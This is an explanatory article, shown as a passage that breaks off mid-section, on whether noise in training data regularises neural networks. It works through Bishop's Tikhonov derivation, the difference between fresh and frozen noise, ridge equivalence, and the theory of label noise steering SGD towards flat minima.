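# Does noise in training data act as a regulariser that improves generalisation in neural networks?

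## What the claim says and what would count as a test

Training-data noise is random error or irrelevant content in the examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as static on a photograph, a picture of a dog labelled "cat", or a page of gibberish in a collection of web text. Engineers usually try to remove it. However, a common argument holds that some noise improves a neural network by acting as a regulariser, which means that it stops the network from fitting its examples too closely. *Harnessing the Power of Noise* (Abdolazimi, Jin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the uses of noise across computing, gives a general version of the argument, in which the noisiness that degrades a system's performance also makes its training data "richer" and the resulting network more robust. People seldom state the argument precisely enough to test, and its versions differ greatly in strength.

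### Training, overfitting and regularisation

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. It takes an input, such as an image, and returns an output, such as a guess at what the image shows. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the answer the network ought to give. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the labels, averaged over the training set. Gradient descent lowers this loss step by step. Starting from random weights θ, the computer works out the gradient ∇L, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

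θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples, which takes far less computation than using all of them. An epoch is one full pass over the training set, and training often runs for dozens or hundreds of epochs.

The purpose of reaching a low training loss is generalisation, which is good performance on examples that were not in the training set. A network overfits when it fits accidents of the training set at the cost of performance on new examples. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, illustrates this with points displaced from a cubic curve by small random errors. A degree-3 polynomial passes near the points. A degree-8 polynomial, which has nine coefficients instead of four, gets closer to them by bending to follow the errors, and so predicts new points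 badly.

One remedy is to allow only simple polynomials. Another is to keep the flexible polynomial and put a price on complexity. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fitted a 15th-degree polynomial with coefficients w₀ to w₁₅ by minimising

misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

so that a large coefficient on x¹⁵ costs much more than the same coefficient on x. The curve can still bend, but only where a bend improves the fit by more than it costs. On three test problems the penalised polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial, whatever the size of the training set.

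A regulariser is anything in training that favours some solutions over others to reduce overfitting. Wilson's penalty is an explicit regulariser because it is a term in the loss. The most familiar explicit regulariser for neural networks is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights. In linear regression, this penalty is called ridge.

Implicit regularisation is a preference among solutions that comes from the training procedure. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a linear model with more weights than training examples, which can fit every label exactly in infinitely many ways. SGD that starts from zero can only reach weights that are weighted sums of the training inputs. If it fits the labels exactly, it therefore finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, even though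 the loss has no term favouring small weights. Experiments in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) had already suggested that some form of implicit regularisation, rather than network size, limits overfitting in neural networks.

Regularisers do not always help, and the gains can be small. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. It reached 85.75% accuracy on new pictures with no explicit regulariser and 86.03% with weight decay. Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) compared common techniques on ten datasets in *Regularisation in neural networks* and found that in many cases regularisation made the results worse. Proving that noise acts as a regulariser would therefore not prove that it improves generalisation.

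### Where the noise is and whether it stays the same

Training data can have noise in the inputs the model is shown, in the labels it is trained to predict, or in both. A language model learns to predict the next word, so each word in its training text is the label for the words before it. A whole document of gibberish therefore adds noise to both inputs and labels.

Whether the noise changes between uses of an example matters more to the argument about overfitting than where the noise occurs. Fresh noise is drawn again each time the example is used, while frozen noise is a fixed error in the dataset.

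| | Fresh | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Input | New random static on the image at every epoch | A blurred photograph in the dataset |
| Label | A coin toss at every step that may flip the label | An annotator's mistake |
| Document | Newly generated random text in each batch | A garbled web page in the collection |

A network can memorise a frozen error. It cannot memorise a fresh one, because there is nothing stable to store. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, the loss is the squared error, and one label in ten is wrong. If the errors are frozen, a flexible enough network can output every label as it stands and bring the loss to zero. This is interpolation: an exact fit to every training label, wrong ones included. Now suppose instead that each label flips with probability 0.1 every time its example comes up. For an example whose true label is +1, the average loss at output f is

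0.9(f − 1)² + 0.1(f + 1)²

which is lowest at f = 0.8 and even there equals 0.36. The best available output has the right sign and a little less confidence. In the curve-fitting picture, fresh noise jiggles the points at every step, so a curve that threads them all in one position misses them in the next. Frozen noise moves the points once, and the degree-8 polynomial threads them where they landed.

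Neural networks can memorise label errors that stay the same throughout training. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, and their networks still fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly, though they did no better than chance on new images. They attribute the fit to the random labels being "fixed and consistent across epochs". Memorisation takes time. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), small networks trained with 20% of the labels corrupted predicted the true label for 96% of the mislabelled examples after five epochs. By epoch 200, the networks had memorised 96–98% of the wrong labels at every noise level from 20% to 80%.

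In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) compared frozen noise, which stays the same throughout training, with fresh noise, which changes at every pass. They randomly changed the colour and geometry of 48,000 training images and expressed each result as the amount of unaltered data that would give the same accuracy. Replacing each image with one frozen altered copy was equivalent to having 0.72 times the original data, while changing the alterations at every pass was equivalent to having 2.12 times. Thirty-two frozen copies of each image were equivalent to 1.87 times, so frozen noise comes closer to fresh noise as the network sees more versions of each example. The distinction also matters less when training makes a single pass over the data, as it may with very large text collections, because a network that sees an error only once has little chance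 to memorise it.

Theorists have proposed two main ways noise might regularise. It could penalise steep functions, and it could make the weights drift towards flat solutions, where the training loss rises slowly as the weights change. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) is an early analysis of label noise as an implicit regulariser.

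Training involves a lot of randomness unrelated to the quality of the data. SGD draws its batches at random, dropout switches off random units at each step, and other methods add random numbers to the weights or gradients. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, sort such techniques by where the noise is added, and separate all deliberately injected noise from the natural errors of data collection. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, found that well-tuned dropout made networks worse at fitting noise without hurting generalisation on real data, so in that work randomness inside the network protected against noise in the dataset. Keeping the two kinds of noise separate matters because dropout's success is sometimes offered as a reason to worry less about dirty data.

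### Four versions of the claim

The statement that noise is good for neural networks can mean any of the following, in rising order of strength.

1. Networks tolerate noise. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), image classifiers learned under very heavy label noise as long as there were enough clean labels as well. For the same quantity of data, though, clean labels always did better. Tolerance of this kind is no evidence of regularisation.

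2. Noise helps a network that has no other regulariser. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, proved a case of this for a two-layer network whose inputs contain a weak signal and a lot of irrelevant variation. Plain gradient descent memorises the irrelevant part and errs on at least 24% of new examples. With fresh label flips at every step the training loss never gets near zero, but the error on new examples does.

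3. Noise helps a network that is already well regularised. An engineer has weight decay, dropout and other tools to hand, and noise is of practical interest only if it adds something to them or does their job better.

4. Engineers should leave their data uncleaned, because the noise in it regularises.

The last version of the claim gives a reason as well as practical advice, and the advice could be right for a different reason. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, come nearest to that advice. They conclude from experiments on language models that, with enough computing power, "the best data filter is no data filter". But they leave open how far low-quality text works as a regulariser and how far it contains useful information, and they expect filtering to stay important where computing power is limited. According to the *MOSS-Image Technical Report*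 (2026), the developers of an image model stopped filtering after removing duplicates and AI-generated pictures in order to keep a broad range of visual content, and they had the captions mention flaws such as watermarks. Neither case shows that the noise itself is useful.

The last version does not follow from the one before it. Even if noise helps a well-regularised network, an engineer could clean the data and then add fresh noise in a chosen amount. To justify leaving the errors in, one would have to show that errors that stay the same throughout training, in whatever amount the data happens to contain, work better than that alternative, or at least that cleaning is not worth the expense.

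### What a test has to rule out

An experiment in which the noisier network does better can mislead in several ways. The first depends on whether the noise was added to the clean data or replaced some of it. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained all their language models for the same number of steps, so a model whose data were 20% random tokens also saw a fifth less real text. Its loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, and that figure combines the harm from the random tokens with the harm from the missing text. Mohri and colleagues instead added junk to an intact pool of documents and compared the best results that each pool could give after enough training. Because the noisier model sees less real text in the first design, a better result there is stronger evidence that noise helps, and a worse result is weaker evidence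 that it harms.

The comparison network also needs properly tuned weight decay. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) states that, for single-layer networks, training with additive Gaussian noise is equivalent to weight decay. If the baseline has too little weight decay, noise may help only by supplying what was missing. In one of Zhang and colleagues' networks, switching weight decay on raised test accuracy from 76.07% to 77.36%, and many of the benefits claimed for noise are no larger. Tuning has to include zero weight decay as an option, because Opperman and colleagues often found that regularisers did harm. Ferianc and colleagues complain that such fair comparisons are scarce.

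The "noise" in an experiment may also carry useful information. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), human annotators made more mistakes on misleading or ambiguous images, and such mistakes give a network accurate information about which classes look alike. The documents with shuffled words that Mohri and colleagues used as one kind of junk still show which words occur together. The altered images in the experiment by Geiping and colleagues show that a car seen from a slightly different angle is still a car. A gain from any of these could come from the information they carry. Randomly generated errors at the same rate make a better test, though even random strings may resemble real text in the length of their words.

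Small gains need checking against the spread between runs. Ru and colleagues tested their models on sentiment classification with a simple classifier on top. On one benchmark, the model trained with 1% random tokens scored 87.25 ± 0.79, against 86.71 ± 0.85 for the clean one. On another, it scored 84.86 ± 0.98, against 85.65 ± 0.88. Both differences are smaller than the spreads. In a table with several benchmarks and several levels of noise, the noisy model will score higher in a few entries by chance.

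The measured gain from noise may also depend on the test data. In-domain tests use data similar to that used to fit the final classifier, while out-of-domain tests use data from a different source, and the same noise can produce different results on the two. Geiping and colleagues found that one frozen copy of each image, altered by the AugMix method, was worth 0.87 times the original data in-domain and 1.77 times on pictures from a slightly different collection. Label noise in image pretraining has shown the reverse pattern. Ru and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which moderate label noise improved in-domain classification, while out-of-domain performance got worse as the noise increased.

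## Proofs that input noise penalises steep functions

One of the two proposed mechanisms, a penalty on steep functions, applies to noise in the inputs. Elman and Zipser's *Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988) gave an early demonstration that such noise can help. They trained small networks to recognise nine spoken syllables, such as "ba" and "gu", using half of 505 recordings of one man's voice for training and half for testing. When they multiplied each input value by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5, the error on the test recordings fell from 16% to 10% for whole syllables, from 7.9% to 5.0% for consonants and from 1.5% to 0.3% for vowels. Their training rule had no weight decay, so the result concerns networks without an explicit regulariser. Adding random noise that did not depend on the size of each value made the networks worse.

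*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) cites a later demonstration by Sietsma and Dow (1991). The informal explanation is that fresh noise blurs the data. *Effects of Training with Noisy Inputs* (Reed and Marks, 1999) explains that averaging over the noise smooths the learned function, which helps because many functions of interest are smooth. Reed and Marks trained a network with 671 weights on only 31 points, and it learned a contorted boundary between two classes. The same network, trained for just as long with noise of standard deviation 0.1 on the inputs, learned a much smoother boundary.

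### Bishop's derivation

Bishop's proof makes this explanation exact for small amounts of noise. Take a network with one input x, one output f(x) and a label y, trained on squared error. Each time the example comes up, the computer adds a fresh random number ξ to x, with mean zero and variance s². Training therefore lowers the average of (f(x + ξ) − y)². If the noise is small, the output at the shifted input depends almost entirely on the value, slope and curvature of f at x:

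f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξf′(x) + ½ξ²f″(x)

Substituting this into the squared error, and dropping everything smaller than ξ², gives

(f − y)² + 2ξ(f − y)f′ + ξ²[(f′)² + (f − y)f″]

The next step is to average over the noise. Since ξ is zero on average, the middle term disappears. Since ξ² is s² on average, the rest becomes

(f − y)² + s²(f′)² + s²(f − y)f″

The first term is the ordinary loss and the second is a penalty on the squared slope. The third term is a problem because it has no lower bound, so a network could in principle lower its loss by fitting a sharply curved function. Webb derived this expression in 1993, and Bishop later showed that the third term vanishes at the minimum.

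Without noise, the loss is lowest when f(x) equals the average label of the examples at x. If three-quarters of them have the label 1 and the rest have the label 0, the best output is 0.75. The individual errors f − y are then −0.25 and 0.75, but they average to zero. Adding noise of variance s² moves the best output by an amount of order s², so the average error at each x is also of order s² at the new minimum. The third term multiplies that average by s², which makes the term of order s⁴ and negligible beside the slope penalty.

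What remains, for a network with any number of inputs, is

average of (f(x) − y)² + s² × average of ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ‖∇f(x)‖² is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each input, such as each pixel of an image. Statisticians call a penalty of this form Tikhonov regularisation. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for outputs that represent probabilities, Bishop obtained the same penalty with each squared slope divided by f(1 − f). A polynomial that bends sharply to reach every displaced point has steep slopes around those points, and so incurs a large penalty.

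The same calculation gives no penalty for noise on the labels. If a fresh error ε with mean zero shifts the label at each step, the average of (f − y − ε)² is (f − y)² plus the variance of ε. The variance is a constant, so it does not favour one function over another. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, concluded that weak noise of this kind "cannot improve generalization". The average loss has the same minimum with or without fresh label noise, so any benefit from the noise would have to come from the path that the weights take during training.

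In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop argued that if noise is equivalent to a known penalty, it is usually better to add the penalty to the loss and skip the noise. To train with noise, methods that process the whole dataset at once need many noisy copies of every example, which takes far more computation than the explicit penalty. An engineer can also set the strengths of several explicit penalties separately and use them to build in prior knowledge, such as the fact that a shifted letter is still the same letter.

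### The linear case in numbers

A linear model f(x) = bx has no curvature, so the derivation is exact for any amount of noise. The average loss is

average of (bx − y)² + s²b²

and this is ridge regression. Sarle (2002), in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 3 of 7*, a guide for an internet discussion group, works out the case with many inputs. Suppose each of n examples appears in a large number of noisy copies. Per set of n copies, the noise adds ns² to the sum of squares of each input and cancels out everywhere else, which is exactly what a ridge penalty of ns² does. In a linear model, therefore, fresh input noise can do nothing that well-tuned ridge does not do already. Deeper networks are different, because the slope of the output depends on how the layers combine and not only on the size of the weights. There the two methods are related but not equivalent.

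With one input, the slope that minimises the loss is

b = average of xy / (average of x² + s²)

If the input has variance 1 (and mean zero) and the noise has variance 0.25, the fitted slope is the clean slope divided by 1.25, or multiplied by 0.8. Whether this shrinkage helps depends on how good the clean estimate was. Suppose that the true slope is 1, and that the clean estimate is right on average but varies between training sets with variance v. Its expected squared error is then v. The shrunken estimate has an error from being too low on average and a smaller error from varying:

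(1 − 0.8)² + 0.8²v = 0.04 + 0.64v

If the data are scarce or unreliable, v might be 0.5, and the noise reduces the expected error from 0.5 to 0.36. With 25 times as many examples, v is 0.02, and the same noise raises the error from 0.02 to 0.053. The break-even point is about v = 0.11.

In this example, the best noise variance equals v. When v is 0.5, noise of variance 0.5 reduces the error to 0.33. When v is 0.02, the best noise variance reduces the error only from 0.02 to 0.0196, a gain that no experiment on neural networks would detect. Sarle states that, under the usual statistical assumptions, some positive amount of noise always improves a linear fit, but no formula based on the training data is guaranteed to find that amount. Sarle adds that less noise is needed when there are more training examples. The rule that some noise always helps assumes more examples than inputs, and it can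 fail when there are fewer.

### Noise that stays in the inputs

Now suppose the noise is measurement error. Someone recorded each x once, with an error of variance 0.25, and every pass over the data uses the same wrong value. The fitted slope still shrinks to about 0.8 of its true value, but the errors no longer cancel within each example, so the fit also picks up chance correlations between the errors and the labels.

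To estimate the harm this does, suppose the labels have random errors of variance 10. Then v is 0.5 with 20 examples and 0.02 with 500.

| Expected squared error of the slope | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs, no regulariser | 0.50 | 0.020 |
| Fresh noise, variance 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.053 |
| Frozen noise, variance 0.25 | about 0.45 | about 0.056 |
| Clean inputs, best ridge penalty | 0.33 | 0.0196 |

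Frozen noise causes as much bias as fresh noise but, when data are scarce, gives only about a third of the benefit. It does better than an unregularised fit in the first column but worse than ridge on clean inputs in both columns. Sarle goes further, writing that noise in the actual data "is never a good thing", whereas deliberately added noise can help with smooth functions and small training sets. The shrunken slope of 0.8 is correct only for predicting from new readings taken with the same faulty instrument.

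Frozen noise regularises a flexible network even less. Bishop's penalty appears only because averaging over ξ removes the term 2ξ(f − y)f′. With a single fixed value of ξ, that term remains, and the network can fit the displaced example exactly.

Dhifallah and Lu (2021), in *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training*, studied the case between drawing noise once and redrawing it throughout training, by giving each example ℓ noisy copies before training began. They used a random-feature model, a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the second is trained. In such models, the error on new examples peaks when the network has just enough trainable weights to fit its training set exactly. That number equals the number of examples without copies and is ℓ times as large with them, because each noisy copy is another point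 to fit. Below that larger size, the copies improve generalisation.

As ℓ grows, training on the noisy copies becomes equivalent to training on clean inputs with a slightly different activation function and a weighted ridge penalty. Simulations with between 70 and 180 copies were close to this limit. Training for a hundred epochs with fresh noise each time uses a comparable number of copies. The error was lowest at an intermediate noise level, as in the linear example. The analysis assumes that the random features can be replaced by Gaussian (bell-curve) variables with matching averages and correlations. Dhifallah and Lu support this conjecture with simulations but do not prove it.

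### How far the theorem reaches

Bishop's result holds for small noise, and what counts as small depends on how quickly the function changes. For squared error, an exact version holds at any noise level. The average loss at an example equals

(f̄(x) − y)² + variance of f(x + ξ)

where f̄ is the function f after blurring by the noise. Training therefore fits the blurred function to the labels and penalises any variation in the output that the noise causes. When the noise is small, blurring changes little and the variance is close to s²‖∇f‖², which gives Bishop's formula. *Noise Injection* (1997) approaches the problem in a similar way. It treats the averaging as a diffusion process, like heat spreading through a solid, and uses this to assess where the small-noise approximation is valid.

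Blurring does damage when the true function is steep. With plenty of data spread evenly over the inputs, a network trained with fresh noise learns the true function blurred by that noise. If the true function is sin(x) and the noise has standard deviation 0.3, the learned wave keeps 96% of its height. For sin(10x), which oscillates ten times as fast, it keeps only about 1%, and more data would not fix this. Blurring may also explain why plain noise hurt Elman and Zipser's networks while noise proportional to the input helped, since proportional noise leaves small input values almost intact.

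The proof also relies on a large dataset. Bishop needed the errors f − y to average out at every x, but a real training set usually has only one example at each x. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, warn that the second-derivative term may not vanish then. If the network's predictions are too high or too low on average, the term may even encourage strong curvature. According to *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* (2026), the term does vanish if the network is close to linear over the range of the noise or if its errors are close to zero. Because errors shrink during training, the approximation is more accurate late in training than at the start.

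Even then, the penalty controls the slope only near the training points, because noise only shifts existing examples. Reed and Marks contrast this with the usual smoothness penalty, which theorists define over all possible inputs. Rifai and colleagues give the extreme case of a function with a narrow spike at a training point. The slope is zero at the tip, so a penalty on the slope alone would not penalise the spike. Actual noise does better because it moves the input off the tip, and the higher-order terms of the expansion include a penalty on curvature.

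Some measurements agree well with the theory. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Rifai and colleagues' networks had a test error of 1.33% with input noise and 1.31% with an explicit slope penalty, against 1.82% with neither. The results in *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) agree less well. The paper applies Bishop's argument to an image-generating model for finding artefacts in pictures of tissue. LoRA adapts a large model by training a small set of added weights. The experiment added fresh noise to the vector that controls what the model generates. The penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise, so it should grow 64-fold across the eightfold range of noise tested. The measured benefit stayed the same across that range, so the size of the slope penalty does not explain how much the noise helped.

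### Noise with a shape

Bishop assumed that the noise is equally strong in every direction and zero on average. Recent extensions drop one assumption or the other. When the noise varies more in some directions than in others, the penalty becomes

∇fᵀΣ∇f

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the noise. If one input has noise of variance 1 and another has independent noise of variance 0.01, a slope of 1 adds a hundred times as much to the loss in the first direction as in the second. *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech* uses this to make a speech decoder less sensitive to artefacts in brain recordings. Training adds realistic artefact noise to the signals, and the decoder learns to respond weakly in the directions where artefacts vary most.

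*Staying on the Manifold* (2025) starts from the same slope penalty and studies noise that follows the geometry of the data. Photographs, for example, fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel patterns, and adding ordinary static moves them outside it. Noise that follows the data's geometry builds in an engineer's knowledge of which changes are irrelevant, so a gain from it is weaker evidence that randomness itself helps.

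The other assumption fails for impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with black or white. A white pixel can only become darker, so the average shift is not zero and the first-order term in the expansion no longer cancels. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) derives the training objective for this case, which consists of the ordinary loss, a term that depends on how steeply the loss changes with the input, and a curvature term. The noise still discourages sensitivity to the input, but training no longer reduces to Bishop's single penalty. The theorem fits text even less well, because replacing one word with another is never a very small shift.

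### Irrelevant inputs as a ridge penalty

Noise can also enter a dataset as extra inputs unrelated to the answer, such as hundreds of irrelevant measurements on each patient. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, proved that such inputs can regularise a linear regression even though their values stay fixed during training. They added q columns of random numbers with mean zero and variance λ/q to the real inputs. With enough columns, the model can fit every label exactly. They chose the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, which is the one gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero. As q grows, the coefficients on the real inputs approach those of ridge regression with penalty λ.

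The reason is that the random columns absorb whatever the real inputs fail to explain. Let rᵢ be the part of label i that the real inputs leave over. The random columns must supply it, because the fit is exact. When there are very many of them, each example has its own pattern of random values, almost uncorrelated with every other example's pattern. Producing rᵢ from that pattern adds rᵢ²/λ to the sum of squared coefficients. The smallest exact fit therefore minimises

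Σβⱼ² + Σrᵢ²/λ

where βⱼ are the coefficients on the real inputs. Multiplying by λ gives Σrᵢ² + λΣβⱼ², which is the ridge loss. On a new example the random columns contain new values, and their contributions add up to almost nothing. The model has memorised the errors in its labels, but in coefficients that barely affect its predictions.

Kobak and colleagues checked this in a simulation with 64 examples and 50 real inputs, where the best ridge penalty was 31. Adding about 200 random columns with the matching variance gave very nearly the same error as ridge. Adding only a few raised the error, which kept rising as the total number of columns approached the number of examples and fell only after the total passed it. Kobak and colleagues call the method "arguably bizarre but viable". *Getting Better from Worse* (2020) concludes that a model with suitable noise columns beats the original unregularised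 model whenever the best ridge penalty is above zero, though ridge achieves the same error without the extra columns.

Too much noise can hurt here too. When each random column had variance 1, predictions were best with a certain number of columns, and adding more shrank the coefficients too far. The best additional ridge penalty then became negative, so undoing some of the shrinkage improved the predictions. Real datasets can be in this position before any noise columns are added. Kobak and colleagues predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes, and for five of the ten the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error. They attribute this to the many directions in which the gene data vary only slightly, which act like the random columns. *Shrinkage to Infinity* (2025) repeated another of their experiments, with a few changes, and found that undoing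 some of the shrinkage again beat the plain minimum-size fit. Extra noise columns could only make such a fit worse. Kobak and colleagues say their results do not explain how deep networks generalise, because their proof requires a linear model.

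## Proofs that fresh label noise steers training towards flat solutions

An's argument that weak, fresh label noise cannot improve generalisation is based on the average loss. Blanc, Gupta, Valiant and Valiant point out in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* that it misses a small effect on the path of the weights. When a network has many exact fits to its training set, SGD without label noise stops at the first one it reaches, but with label noise it drifts slowly along the set of exact fits towards flatter ones. This drift alone does not show that flatter fits predict better.

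### The drift in a network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the drift has one weight in each of two layers, u and v, and its output is the product uv. Suppose the only training label is 1. Every pair of weights with uv = 1 fits it exactly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1). If the loss is ½(uv − 1)² and each step adds a fresh error ε to the label, gradient descent makes the updates

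u ← u − ηve and v ← v − ηue, where e = uv − 1 − ε

Squaring the new weights and subtracting gives an exact rule for how unequal they are:

u² − v² ← (1 − η²e²)(u² − v²)

*The Map Behind the Flow* (Hofmann, 2026) uses this rule to compare training with and without noise. Without noise, e shrinks to zero as the network fits the label, and the imbalance then stops changing, so a network that reaches (2, 0.5) stays there. With noise, e keeps fluctuating, so nearly every step makes the two weights a little more equal.

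Once the weights are nearly equal, label noise with variance σ² shrinks the imbalance between them by a fraction of about η²σ²/(1 − η) per step. With η = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, the imbalance takes about 6,200 steps to halve, while the misfit to the label shrinks by a fifth at every step. Training therefore fits the label quickly, then drifts very slowly towards equal weights. Halving the step size makes the drift about four times slower.

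The balanced weights are also the flattest. A small change in u alters the output v times as much, and a small change in v alters it u times as much, so the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction is u² + v². That curvature is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 100 at (10, 0.1).

### The general theorem and the cause of the drift

Blanc and colleagues proved a version of this for networks of any depth and width with smooth activation functions. For each training example, let ∇f(xᵢ) be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, which lists how much the output would change if each weight changed slightly. (Bishop's penalty for input noise uses the gradient with respect to the inputs.) They define

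R(θ) = average over the training examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²

In the two-weight network, R is u² + v². The theorem applies to SGD with squared loss and independent label errors at each step. An exact fit attracts SGD if it is a local minimum of R among the exact fits. SGD moves away from an exact fit if a small move along the set of exact fits would lower R. When the loss is half the squared error, R at an exact fit equals the curvature of the training loss summed over all directions, so a low R means a flat solution.

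The drift can be explained by picturing the exact fits as the floor of a valley. If w is the distance of the weights from the floor and H is the curvature across the valley, the loss is ½Hw². The valley is narrower where H is larger.

Each noisy label moves the weights sideways by a random amount with variance η²σ²H. The slope of the valley pulls them back by a fraction ηH of their distance from the floor. For small steps, the two effects balance when the variance of w is ησ²/2. This variance does not depend on H, because a steeper valley strengthens both the random movement and the pull. Physicists call random motion with a steady pull back to the centre an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, which is where the paper's title comes from.

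Away from the floor, the loss also slopes along the valley. If z is the position along it, this slope is ½w²H′(z), and moving downhill means moving to where the valley is wider. Since w appears squared, knocks to the left and to the right push the weights the same way along the valley and do not cancel. On average, each step makes the change

z ← z − (η²σ²/4)H′(z)

This is gradient descent on the curvature. It is slower than the initial fit because its rate contains η² rather than η.

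The drift needs at least two layers of trainable weights. In linear regression, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input, so R is the same for every exact fit and fresh label noise does not cause this drift. Fresh input noise still acts as ridge regularisation there.

### An example in which the predictions change

All the exact fits in the two-weight network compute the same output, so moving to a flatter one does not improve any prediction. For the drift to affect generalisation, the exact fits must disagree about new examples. They do in a model with squared weights,

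f(x) = x₁u₁² + x₂u₂²

Suppose the training set has one example, x = (1, 2) with label 2, and write β₁ and β₂ for the squared weights. The model fits the example exactly whenever β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. The gradient of the output with respect to the weights is (2x₁u₁, 2x₂u₂), which gives

R = 4x₁²β₁ + 4x₂²β₂ = 4β₁ + 16β₂

| Exact fit (β₁, β₂) | Output at (1, 0) | Output at (0, 1) | R | β₁ + β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
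| (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 14.4 | 1.2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

The middle row is the minimum-norm fit, which gradient descent from zero would find if the model were linear in β. Label noise drives the weights away from it towards (2, 0), a sparse fit, meaning it uses only some of the inputs. The exact fits lie on a straight line and R is a weighted sum of β₁ and β₂, so R is lowest at an end of the line, where either β₁ or β₂ is zero.

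Training with label noise has found the true rule from a single example if that rule uses only the first input, but the noise has made the predictions worse if the rule uses only the second. The last column is the penalty in the lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and is popular for finding sparse rules. The lasso would give (0, 1) here. The two penalties rank the solutions differently because the second input is twice as large as the first, and they rank them the same way when all inputs have the same average square.

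Blanc and colleagues tested their prediction on a larger problem of this kind, called matrix sensing. The task is to recover an unknown table of numbers from randomly weighted sums of its entries. Their table was symmetric, with 100 rows and columns, so it had 5,050 free entries, but SGD had only 2,500 sums to learn from. Recovery was possible because the true table had rank 5, meaning that five columns of 100 numbers were enough to generate it. The model was a product UUᵀ, where U is a 100-by-100 table of weights. Training error fell quickly to zero with and without label noise. Test error levelled off at a high value without noise. With noise it also fell to zero, but only after a much longer time, inversely proportional to η², as the theory predicts.

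For random measurements like these, R is proportional on average to the sum of the squared entries of U. Weight decay penalises this sum, just as it penalises u² + v² in the two-weight network. In these cases, label noise slowly leads to the exact fit that a small amount of weight decay would reach directly. The experiment compared label noise only with plain SGD, so it shows a benefit over using no regulariser.

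A second experiment trained two-layer networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without noise, SGD ran from five random starts and fitted every point each time, but it drew five different curves. With noise, all ten random starts led to simple curves with few bends. In one pair of runs, the curve was about 5.2 units long without noise and 4.3 with it.

### From a local result to whole training runs

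The theorem of Blanc and colleagues is local, guaranteeing only a move of about η^0.4 away from an exact fit that is not a local minimum of R. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, note that the proof requires steps so small that such a move would not noticeably change the predictions. In several later papers, researchers tried to prove that the drift continues.

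In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied the squared-weight model with many inputs, of which only r affect the label. They proved that SGD with label noise finds the true rule from any starting size, given on the order of r² examples (ignoring logarithms). A label error changes each weight in proportion to its current size. A weight that grows by 10% and then shrinks by 10% ends at 99% of its original value, so these random changes gradually shrink the weights. Fitting the data restores the weights that the model needs, while the rest keep shrinking. Gaussian noise added directly to the weights fails, because its strength does not fall as the weights shrink.

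With 100 inputs and weights that start at 1, the theorem needs label errors of order 10,000, although the true labels are sums of a few numbers of ordinary size. It also needs three successive step sizes. HaoChen and colleagues remark that the lasso, a standard explicit regulariser, could recover the same rule from a number of examples of order r, which is the best possible. So even in the model where the proof is strongest, explicit regularisation needs less data than label noise does.

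They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Large batches, which average away much of SGD's own randomness, gave worse results than small ones. Adding label noise to large-batch training raised test accuracy by around 15 percentage points, while the best amount of Gaussian noise raised it by around 2. The label noise replaced the randomness that large batches had removed, bringing accuracy level with ordinary small-batch training but not above it.

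Damian and colleagues proved a result for general models. If training starts near an exact fit, SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) of

training loss + (ησ²/B) × flatness penalty

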